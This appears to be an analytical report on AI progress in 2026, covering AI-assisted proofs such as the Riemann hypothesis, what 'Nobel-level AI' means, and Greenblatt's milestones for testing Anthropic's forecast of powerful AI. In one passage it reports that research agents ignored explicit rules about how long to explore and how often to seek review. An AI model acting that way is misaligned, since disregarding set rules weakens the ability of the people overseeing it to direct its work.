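The October figures imply a success rate of about 9%, but that rate is unreliable and would not apply to other problems. OpenAI left out results it considered minor, some of the published ones may be wrong, and nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000 problems. Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. That list would be at least as useful to forecasters as the manuscripts, because they could see what kinds of problems the model can't yet solve and then check which of them the next model solves.

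In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Its proof is therefore less likely to reflect selection than earlier successes, which might have been famous problems that happened to suit AI. The hypothesis was also one of the five Millennium problems on which OpenAI's agents had reported no solution in September, and Alpöge and Claude had a proof about ten weeks later. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a problem will stay unsolved, particularly if researchers cut the attempt short to work on something else.

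### Why formal verification makes large searches pay

Spending millions of dollars on a search is worthwhile only if the searcher can recognise success. Until recently, formal verification was too laborious to help much. Large formalisation projects relied on teams of volunteers (Computational Complexity, 2026). Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who worked a few hours at weekends to formalise the prime number theorem, which mathematicians had proved in 1896. GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. When AI systems can write the formal version, a company can run thousands of agents and quickly learn whether any has succeeded.

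According to OpenAI, though, the agents found the proof before it was formalised. Lean made that result credible, but there is no sign that it guided the search. Lean played a more active part in shortening the Riemann proof, because Sernau's team could rewrite the argument and use the software to check that it still held. Checkable answers also help during training. It is hard to say how much each effect contributed, since neither company has published enough about how it trained its models.

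Software can confirm that a formal proof establishes a given statement, but experts still have to confirm that the statement means what its author claims and that the proof does not depend on extra assumptions. Some of OpenAI's earlier Lean proofs had such shortcomings, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. The check was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's library already contained a statement of it that experts had examined. When the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof on 29 November, its formal version assumed three theorems from the literature without proving them, so someone still had to confirm that Axiom had stated them correctly.

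### Would the same approach work in experimental science?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety advocate, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Some of the evidence outside mathematics supports him. Agents found effective training methods when they had several good benchmarks to optimise, and Claude improved antibodies when a laboratory could measure how strongly they bound.

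The proof may also be evidence of more than efficient searching. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Rubinstein's guide describes a surprising connection between prime numbers and elliptic curves. If Claude found this connection, the proof would show an ability that scientists also need when they form hypotheses. But Alpöge's account gives him much of the credit for the early ideas, so it is still unclear whether Claude found it.

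There is also good reason to think AI abilities are uneven. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Results from the summer of 2026 fit this picture. Anthropic's top model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, while agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two machine-learning papers that experts rejected. Those agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, whereas Riemann and Clay had already stated their problems exactly, leaving only the question of whether a proof was valid.

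Laboratory science also has no equivalent of a 28-minute check. BigHat's automated laboratory tests about 100 antibody versions a week. At that pace, running one test for each of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model would take about 40 weeks, and antibody binding is among the quicker things to measure in biology. More agents would produce more hypotheses but would not speed up the tests.

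The mathematical results are therefore a good reason to expect faster progress in theoretical physics, algorithm design and other work where a computer can do most of the checking. In experimental science, they make it more likely that an AI system will soon propose an important idea, but they do less to raise the chance that anyone will soon confirm it. In drug development, confirmation could come years after the idea, because a molecule that an AI system designs in an afternoon still has to go through human trials.

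## What "Nobel-level AI" can mean

There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cannot win one. Whether the proof makes Claude a "Nobel-level" system depends on what the label means, and each meaning requires different evidence. The label can mean that a system can answer hard questions in a field as well as a laureate in that field, that it does a laureate's research for weeks or months, that it has made a discovery good enough to win a prize, or that its work has won one.

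| Meaning | What would support the claim | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Laureates and AI systems answer the same new questions, and experts mark them without knowing which is which | GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the hardest GPQA questions, but the test's human scores come from doctoral-level experts, not laureates |
| Sustained work | Experts compare whole projects by AI systems with those of leading scientists | Experts rejected both machine-learning papers by Claude agents; Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks |
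| Discovery | Other scientists confirm a finding and build on it | Several major theorems; only preliminary findings in laboratory science |
| Award | A Nobel announcement | None for work done by an AI system |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to researchers behind Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, according to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel*. AlphaFold is useful for little else, so it was central to prize-winning science without having a laureate's general ability. Conversely, a scientist with that ability may never make a prize-winning discovery.

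### Amodei's definition and Anthropic's three wordings

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined powerful AI as a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" in "pure intelligence". The definition seems to be about ability, but his examples are achievements, and the first is a discovery: such a model could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. A footnote counts creativity as part of intelligence, along with reasoning, learning and planning.

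Under Amodei's definition, powerful AI can also take on tasks that last "hours, days, or weeks" and complete them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Most research projects take longer than that, and an employee usually starts from somebody else's question. Amodei also specifies that the computers used for training could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that the copies could work separately or together. The definition does not mention awards, and the discoveries in biology that come later in the essay are predictions of what powerful AI would achieve.

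One result can therefore satisfy part of the definition and leave the rest open. The Riemann proof meets the requirement to prove an unsolved theorem, if Levent Alpöge's guidance doesn't disqualify it, but it is hardly evidence about novels or biology. The comparison with a laureate is also ambiguous, because outdoing a chemistry laureate at biology is much easier than outdoing a biology laureate at biology. Amodei probably meant the harder version, since he also requires AI to be more skilled than the most capable humans at any task a person can do through a computer.

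Anthropic's statements about when powerful AI will arrive differ widely in confidence. Amodei wrote in the essay that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House's science and technology office that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But in a blog post about that submission, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed the claim to Amodei's essay. In a Politico interview that Willison quoted, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said such systems "will be built" in the same period.

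Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 can truthfully say that it "could" come that early, but "we expect" normally means that something is more likely than not. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* interprets "we expect" as a probability above 50% and "could" as perhaps above 25%. Anthropic's blog post also gave a narrower period than its submission, which had allowed for the whole of 2027.

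Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic was more certain but allowed more time, writing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. One can consistently believe that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 and will almost certainly arrive by January 2029. The blog post's claim does not follow from either belief.

Anthropic's later statements were more cautious. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. By August, Anthropic's *Policy* page gave the timing as "the next few years".

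The standard has changed as well. Amodei described a model smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. The definition in the 2025 submission only requires matching or exceeding laureates across most disciplines, and it no longer mentions writing novels or running millions of copies. The policy page describes systems smarter than laureates "in many fields". A system that beat laureates in 10 fields out of 30 might meet the policy page's definition, but it would fail the other two.

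### Clark's prediction and the Nobel Turing Challenge

In his text of a lecture he gave at Oxford on 20 May 2026, Clark (2026, *Import AI 458*) predicted that in April 2027 a team of humans and an AI system would make "a discovery that will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". He gave no date for the prize, so he could still turn out to be right even if no such prize had been awarded by 2045.

The prediction changed as other people repeated it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, which drew on The Guardian, stays close to the original. TechCentral.ie's headline, *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), describes a breakthrough that is only "possible" and "worthy of" a prize, so the prize need not be awarded. An audience member's *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026) records the prediction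 as a joint team winning the prize itself in April 2027, although the science prizes are announced in October. A comment below the notes, apparently from Clark, still praises their accuracy.

Clark also did not specify how much of the work the AI system must do, and how likely the prediction is to come true depends heavily on this. Nobel committees recognise at least three scientific discoveries a year, so in an average year scientists must make about three that will eventually win. Suppose AI gives substantial help with half of such discoveries. The chance that it helps with at least one of three is then 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If the central idea must instead come from an AI system, and this happens in one in twenty such discoveries, the chance is 14%. These percentages are only illustrative.

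The Nobel Turing Challenge is much stricter about the role of AI. Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony AI, proposed it in 2016. The goal is to build an AI system that works "fully or highly autonomously" and makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. The computer scientist Yolanda Gil says this means the system must decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse. The system does not have to receive a prize. It also does not have to work as a human scientist does, since *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) suggests that AI may produce an alternative form of science.

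None of the 2026 achievements clearly meets this standard, because people chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, did the experiments on Anthropic's enzyme system and directed OpenAI's agents towards Navier–Stokes.

Supporters of the challenge disagree about how soon an AI system will succeed. Ross King of the University of Cambridge, one of its organisers, told Scientific American in October 2025 that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, in 10 to 50 years. Sam Rodriques, who runs the research laboratory FutureHouse, expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a prize by 2030 at the latest.

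Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI was more cautious because of a test of 57 AI agents. The agents fully completed individual research tasks about 70% of the time, but completed whole projects, from idea to report, only 1% of the time. If a project were a chain of independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, a 1% success rate would correspond to about 13 steps. Current agents would do better, but the test is a reason not to treat ability on separate tasks as evidence that an agent can sustain work over a whole project.

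### Who can win, and how long it takes

Only living people, organisations and institutions are currently eligible for Nobel Prizes, so an AI system can't win one. A prize for its work would have to go to people. At most three people can share a prize, according to La Opinión's *Nueve chatbots predicen los Nobel 2026* (2026).

The Nobel Foundation shows no sign of changing this. Its head, Hanna Stjärne, said in Seoul in September 2026 that AI would not change the principle of rewarding achievements that benefit humanity, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보's *AI가 과학 바꿔도 노벨상 원칙 불변* (2026). Eva Olsson, who helps select physics laureates, added that the selectors focus on finding out who made an advance first.

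Laureates at the same event disagreed about whether an AI system could ever win a Nobel Prize. In *AI 발전하더라도 인간 역할은 변함 없어*, the Korean science reporter 유 (2026) quotes Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 physics prize, as saying no. Craig Mello, a 2006 laureate in medicine, thought an AI system might win, because the prize honours discoveries.

Deciding who was first could be especially hard for AI-assisted work. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system, a committee would have to work out whether a Copenhagen group's unpublished findings had reached the model. It might also have to choose three people from the hundreds at the company who had helped build the system.

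Establishing who made a discovery first is already difficult when all the contributors are human. Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for work that made machine learning with artificial neural networks possible. Grossberg, in *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, argues that other researchers had found the learning method behind deep learning before Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986. He also says that he published overlapping models before several prize-winners did. He has an obvious interest in the question, but his complaint illustrates how a scientist can contribute to a prize-winning field and receive no prize. The physics prize and AlphaFold's share of the chemistry prize both went to people for creating AI methods, not for discoveries that an AI system had made by itself.

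The October 2026 science prizes had nothing to do with AI, but the physics prize illustrates how slowly recognition can come. Francis Halzen won it alone for detecting high-energy neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, from beyond the solar system. He sketched a way to find them with Antarctic ice in 1988, and the IceCube observatory made the first detections in 2013, according to *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Fattaruso, 2026). The prize came 38 years after the idea and 13 years after the discovery. Any figure for the usual delay, such as the 20 years cited earlier, depends on whether one counts from the idea or the discovery.

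The medicine prize went to three scientists for optogenetics, a technique that uses light to control brain cells. NDTV's *Nobel Prize 2026* (2026) traces that research to work on algae in the 1990s. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai shared the chemistry prize for research on mirror-image molecules.

Recognition can also be quick. DeepMind presented the prize-winning version of AlphaFold in 2020, four years before the award. If Clark's discovery happened on schedule in April 2027, a delay like AlphaFold's would put the prize in 2031, and one like IceCube's would put it in 2040. A Nobel Prize is good evidence that a discovery mattered, but the delay before it is too long and varies too much for the prize to show when AI reached a given level.

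Even guessing which established work will win next is hard. Before the 2026 Nobel announcements, journalists asked nine chatbots to name the winners. For the medicine prize, six chose the research behind new obesity drugs. The favourite for chemistry was David Liu, who developed ways to rewrite single letters of DNA, and the favourite for physics was the materials scientist Nicola Spaldin. All of these choices were wrong. One year of predictions is weak evidence, but the chatbots only had to pick from known work, whereas anyone forecasting a prize for AI-made research also has to predict the discovery.

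### One discovery in a forty-year career

An AI system with a laureate's ability might still not make a Nobel-level discovery, partly because such discoveries are rare even for the best scientists. A laureate who makes one prize-winning discovery in a 40-year career averages 0.025 a year. An AI system that matched this laureate in every respect and did one person's work for a year would have about a 2.5% chance of making one. Over 40 years at that rate, its chance of making none would be 0.975^40, or 36%.

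The 2.5% figure is too high for an average scientist of the same ability, because it counts only people who won. Nobody knows how many equally able scientists never win. If there are 19 such scientists for each laureate, their 20 careers, or 800 years of work, produce one winning discovery, a rate of 0.125% a year.

Running many copies could compensate for a low rate. If N copies work independently and each has a yearly chance r, the chance of at least one winning discovery in a year is:

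P = 1 − (1 − r)^N

| Copies working for one year | r = 2.5% | r = 0.125% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.125% |
| 100 | 92% | 12% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 71% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, a company running 10,000 copies of a system with a laureate's ability would need little luck to make a prize-winning discovery. But a million copies would then make 1,250 such discoveries a year, even at the lower rate and at human speed. Amodei, who is optimistic about AI in biology, expects far fewer. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year of the kind that drives the field, and that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. The discoveries he counts are not necessarily prize-winning, and the copies would also work in other fields. Even so, the gap between ten and 1,250 suggests that copies of a system would add much less than the same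 number of independent scientists.

One reason is that copies tend to approach problems in similar ways, as METR's repeated runs and Chen and colleagues' agents suggest. Suppose that 1,000 copies pursued only 20 different ideas, and that each idea was as likely to lead to a winning discovery as a year of one scientist's work. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one such discovery would be 2.5% instead of 71%.

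Experiments impose a different limit. If a five-year project is half thinking and half waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, a system that thinks instantly still needs two and a half years. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of biological progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he thinks many projects could run in parallel, since most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another.

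He has three reasons for expecting greater intelligence to produce more discoveries. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much sooner. Biologists, for example, had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. And many successful projects were small and poorly funded.

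The CRISPR example is his best evidence, because what had been missing was largely an idea. Repeated success by the same people is less persuasive, since an early discovery also brings money, equipment and talented students. IceCube is a counterexample. Halzen had the idea in 1988, but construction did not begin until 2004 and took seven years. A thousand more physicists of his ability might have shortened the planning, but they would still have needed a detector in the ice. Many copies of an AI should therefore increase discoveries most where existing data hold the answer, or where a computer can test an idea. Clark's deadline was less than a year after his lecture, so a discovery in experimental science would probably have to come from a project already well under way.

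The three science Nobel Prizes can go to at most nine people a year, however many discoveries AI systems make. A large increase in discoveries could lengthen the wait between a discovery and its prize, because more good work would compete for the same prizes.

### Answering questions and asking new ones

All of this arithmetic assumes that an AI system can match everything a laureate does. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, disputed that assumption in *The Einstein AI Model*, a March 2025 essay responding to Amodei. Wolf argued that excellent students and original scientists have different skills. A student answers questions that a teacher has already answered, while an original scientist asks something nobody else has thought to ask, often by doubting what everyone believes. Wolf had been a top student but considered himself a mediocre researcher. Since most benchmarks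 test the student's skill, he thought rising scores were weak evidence that AI would make major discoveries.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised a similar objection in Scientific American. He accepts that AI can accelerate science, but thinks that systems that learn about the world only through data will struggle to generate new questions. In one experiment, an AI model learned to predict a planet's orbit without learning the physical laws behind it. Such a model could do well on a test of orbits without being able to explain why planets move as they do.

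Amodei's definition partly avoids the objection because it counts creativity as intelligence, so a system that could only answer other people's questions would not qualify as powerful AI. But Wolf doubted that current methods would produce a system that does qualify, and defining the term can't show whether they will.

Some prize-winning discoveries answer old questions. Scientists had been trying to predict protein structures for decades before AlphaFold succeeded. Such problems require a new method, and the results of 2026, such as Claude's chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, are good evidence that AI can find one. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only repeats what people already believe.

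But people had posed all of those problems. The evidence that AI can find good questions on its own is much weaker. James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues gave an AI system a published paper and its data on RNA. The system found signs that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 were more likely to swell as they died, an idea the paper had not explored. Both this system and the agents that spotted Anthropic's enzyme system picked out something that deserved investigation, but in each case people had chosen the data or the target.

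The main difficulty is choosing questions worth asking, not generating them. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems in its October manuscripts itself. If so, it could produce many new questions, but few that a mathematician would have thought worth asking. Wolf's objection is therefore now much weaker as a claim about new methods, but it remains a serious reason to doubt that AI systems can choose their own research problems well.

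This matters far more for Kitano's challenge than for Clark's prediction. Clark's team includes humans, who can supply the question, while a system that met Kitano's standard would have to find one itself. To test that skill, scientists could rate questions chosen by AI systems and by researchers, without knowing the source of each. Their ratings would be only a first indication, because a question's value may stay unclear for decades. Halzen waited 25 years after his 1988 sketch for the first detections.

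## A worked case: making Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI checkable

A comparison with Nobel laureates doesn't tell anyone how to decide whether Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 has come true. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed criteria of his own. He inferred from Dario Amodei's definition that powerful AI should be able to take over three kinds of work:

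- AI research and development. AI systems would advance the field with almost no human help, at least about as fast as people would have done.
- Remote scientific work. In most relevant fields, AI systems could do nearly all the research that staff at a given company or laboratory do through a computer, once they had enough background information.
- Remote office work. AI systems could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that don't require anyone to be physically present.

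Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, but charitably extended the deadline to the start of July. If AI systems still obviously lacked these abilities then, he would consider the forecast false. This rule is clear if they have none of the three abilities, but less clear if they have one or two. He treated AI research as the minimum, and thought employees of AI companies could judge it fairly easily. The other two would take longer to judge, because an AI system may need an employer's specialised knowledge before anyone can tell whether it can do the work.

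Anthropic's statements ranged from "could" to "we expect", and Greenblatt interpreted them as a probability of about 50%. His own was 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by the deadline, that will be only weak evidence for his view, because he gave this outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic, on his interpretation, gave it about 50%, a ratio of less than two to one. If it does arrive, the ratio will be more than eight to one in Anthropic's favour. He also wanted evidence sooner, while people could still change their plans, so he looked for intermediate milestones.

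### Working backwards from March 2027

Anthropic had given Greenblatt little to help him make its forecast checkable. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and possibly almost all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought the 90% prediction had failed, but he considered it a poor measure of progress anyway. AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, yet employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

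He therefore derived milestones from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. He placed powerful AI halfway between two of its stages, an AI that surpasses the best AI researchers and an AI that can do any remote job. The scenario reaches this midpoint in September 2027, and he moved it to March 2027 to match Anthropic's forecast. He also judged that real AI systems in October 2025 were about four months behind the scenario, at the level it describes for June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that level to powerful AI, but only 17 months remained until March 2027, so each stage had to take about 60% of its original time (17/27 is 0.63).

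In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives six months before powerful AI. Shortening that gap to 60% of its length leaves about three and a half months, which puts the automation of research engineering (writing and running the software for AI experiments) around December 2026. Greenblatt set the earlier milestones by judgement, assuming that progress would speed up.

| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Engineering work AI usually completes alone | Equivalent METR horizon |
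|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | 5 times | many months | about 2,000 hours, if "many" is six |
| December 2026 | not applicable | all research engineering | no equivalent |
| March 2027 | not applicable | powerful AI | no equivalent |

A fivefold speedup means AI helps a company as much as if its research engineers did everything five times as fast, including meetings and software design. Each task's length is the time it would take an engineer who has the right skills but doesn't already know the task. By June, for example, AI should usually be able to write efficient software for running a large language model on Amazon's AI chips. By September, it should be able to do a junior research engineer's job with some management.

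The last column multiplies METR's figure by 0.5, Greenblatt's conversion factor. He guessed that an AI system's time horizon on an AI company's own engineering tasks was half its horizon on METR's tests. A company's tasks are often messier than METR's, which are easy to check, and other studies of fairly realistic software work had found similar or shorter horizons. The factor also fitted his starting estimate of 1.5 hours for October 2025. He did not know how the factor would change. Companies might narrow the gap by training AI systems on their own code.

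### Greenblatt's slower forecast

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in this timeline, so December 2026 would look like the timeline's March milestone. Engineers would be 1.75 times as fast, and AI would typically complete tasks that take nearly a day. METR's trend suggested horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Multiplying 16 hours by 0.5 gives 8 hours, or one working day.

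In reply to a reader, he estimated that horizons would double about every five and a half months, but the fast timeline required them to double in less than a month. For example, going from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings in three months.

He had other reasons for giving powerful AI only a 6% chance. Fully automating engineering requires AI to match the best engineers at their hardest tasks, including rare skills that few tests measure. Even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, he estimated that AI progress would speed up by only about 70%, because research also depends on other kinds of labour and on computing power. Powerful AI might then arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

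Powerful AI by early 2027 would therefore probably need a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Greenblatt thought such breakthroughs happened about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months to March 2027 is about 12%, and it would have to come early enough to matter. A reader reached a similar figure with Laplace's rule, which uses how long a pattern has lasted to estimate the chance that it will break. The rule gave an 11% chance of any upward break in METR's trend by early 2027, so 6% looks plausible for a break as large as Anthropic's forecast required.

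The objection to relying on trends that Greenblatt took most seriously was that AI systems had been doing useful software engineering on their own for only about a year and a half, a short record to extrapolate from, and might improve quickly at long tasks once companies started training them for such tasks. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

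### How 2026 compared with the two timelines

METR's results passed Greenblatt's benchmark forecasts more than half a year early. In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about three hours at 80% (Naam gives four). With the conversion factor, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to a day of internal work, the fast timeline's milestone for March.

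Greenblatt's estimates also put AI close to that milestone. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that at the start of April AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast. He put the horizon for Anthropic's internal tasks at about five hours, but this time he compared AI with engineers who already knew the code. A newcomer would need longer for the same work, so five hours on this measure could equal a full day on the earlier one. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he raised his estimate of engineers' speed to about 1.75 times, a level he hadn't expected until the end of the year.

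On the fast timeline, AI would then complete two-week tasks in June and many months of work by September, but the available evidence suggests it fell far short of both. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models converts to 15 to 20 hours of internal work, or two to two and a half days. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought a 100-hour horizon was plausible by the end of 2026. Even that would convert to 50 hours, less than the June milestone. At OpenAI, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October. None of these figures measures Anthropic's internal tasks directly, but all are well below two weeks.

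One kind of work advanced much faster. Under the fast timeline, AI would usually complete massive, easily checked software projects, such as rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust, by about October or November 2026. But in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that by 1 March AI could already complete half of such tasks at lengths somewhere between a month and several years, provided they didn't require new ideas. He had set agents two large software projects and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. In one project, the agents' program came close to or surpassed a commercial one in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features.

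The agents could write their own tests and keep correcting the program until it passed, so a mistake rarely ruined the project. They made much less progress on an AI research task that was also easy to check, completing between a few days' and a little over a week's work. Greenblatt thought the main obstacle was finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

This result also showed a weakness in using a single conversion factor. Greenblatt now estimated that horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. He had expected them to be about four times as long. He still estimated that horizons on internal tasks were a third to a half as long as on METR's tests, close to his original guess. The same AI system's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on internal ones.

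### Anthropic's measures of its own automation

December's milestone was that AI would do all research engineering. Anthropic's figures show rapid automation but nothing close to that. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Claude also wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software in May. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how much faster the company works, since an engineer who writes no code may still spend a day deciding what an experiment should test.

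Some independent evidence also counts against full automation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the two rejected machine-learning papers, reports that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek a review. An AI system would have to be more dependable than that to run a research programme without human help, although newer models may be more dependable.

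Anthropic's productivity survey is especially hard to interpret. The company reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt points out that this could mean several things. One is that employees would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, though they may have chosen that work because AI is good at it. Another is that they work four times as fast at everything, which would benefit the company far more. He thought the second was very unlikely and estimated the speed-up across all work at about 1.55 times.

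He also gave a rough formula for how much faster work would speed up AI progress:

P = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Here L is how many times faster AI effectively makes employees work, and P is how many times faster AI progresses. The formula assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from using more computing power for training, which faster work does not affect. The exponent is below one because algorithm research also needs computing power for experiments. If L is 4, P is about 1.75, and doubling the pace of progress requires an L of about 5.3.

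### Did the pace of progress double?

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic, in its August risk report, did not believe its models had crossed its warning line, at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In September Anthropic likewise found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. But its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

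METR investigated inside the company and reached a higher figure. Its best guess was a speed-up of about two times by October, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and it attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its line already. That conclusion depends partly on whether one counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share, because 80% of the increase gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times from AI alone.

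Greenblatt's formula lets us compare METR's result with his milestones. A 1.8-fold speed-up from AI implies that employees work about four times as fast, which falls between the June and September milestones. Applying the same 80% share to METR's range gives 1.75 to about 9 times as fast. The low end equals Greenblatt's slow forecast for December, and the high end exceeds the fast timeline's September milestone. The comparison is rough because his milestones apply only to engineers, METR's baseline already included some help from AI, and he was unsure of the formula's exponent.

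So we can't tell from METR's result which timeline better describes the speed of Anthropic's engineers. Outsiders can't settle this with public models either, because much of the evidence comes from the scores of three unreleased models. Without those scores, thezvi notes, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

### Objections and changed forecasts

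Several readers doubted Greenblatt's assumptions when the post appeared. One argued that horizons had recently been doubling every three and a half months, which would make his forecast too slow. METR's later results support this argument. But even at that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in October 2025 would grow to only about seven and a half hours by June 2026, far less than two weeks. Another reader expected progress to level off by the end of 2025 unless someone found a new method, but the results of 2026 are strong evidence against that.

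Others doubted that Anthropic really held the forecast. One reader thought it was a slightly outdated company position that nobody had formally withdrawn. Another pointed to Anthropic's projection of $70 billion in revenue for 2028, which seemed small for a company that expected to have powerful AI by then. A third replied that companies have reasons to keep financial projections modest, and that such a large change might not fit into an ordinary projection. The revenue figure is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic believed.

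Anthropic had already become more cautious by May 2026. That month, Jack Clark gave a 30% chance that an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028. This ability is close to the first of Greenblatt's three, though somewhat stricter. Powerful AI would also need the other two, so Clark's figures suggest a probability well below 50% for early 2027. They don't show whether Clark had changed his mind or whether 50% had always been too high a reading of Anthropic's forecast.

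Greenblatt moved in the opposite direction, and by spring 2026 he had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He admitted that he had badly underestimated AI on large, easily checked projects. Even so, the Dwarkesh podcast later gave his median date for automated AI research as 2031. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI progress in 2026 to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, well below METR's best guess.

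In the original post, Greenblatt specified how different results should change people's minds. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the fast timeline, he would bring his own dates forward and Anthropic should probably move its dates back. Progress on task length in 2026 fits this description, and both sides changed their forecasts roughly as he had proposed.

### How much depended on Greenblatt's reading

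Greenblatt, not Anthropic, set the milestones, so missing them counts most directly against his timeline. He assumed that Anthropic expected fairly steady progress, but someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could still believe the forecast after AI missed the June and September milestones. He also had to decide which abilities powerful AI included and what probability "we expect" conveyed. A reader who took the forecast to mean a 25% chance would count the missed milestones much less against Anthropic.

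His use of *AI 2027* is easier to defend. He argued that powerful AI could hardly arrive by early 2027 unless AI greatly accelerated its own development, which is the scenario's central mechanism. But he also took the order and spacing of the later milestones from the scenario, and he assumed that speed, task length and large software projects would advance roughly together. They did not in 2026, when AI handled large, easily checked projects months earlier than forecast but still failed many ordinary research tasks that take a person a few hours.

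The task lengths were the most useful part of the method because they soon differed widely between the two timelines. At Greenblatt's doubling time of five and a half months, AI would complete six-hour internal tasks by September 2026, while in the fast timeline it would complete many months of work. The difference is roughly a hundredfold, so even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten could help distinguish the timelines. The speed milestones were much closer together, at less than 2 times versus 5 times, and nobody measured speed precisely enough to choose between the timelines.

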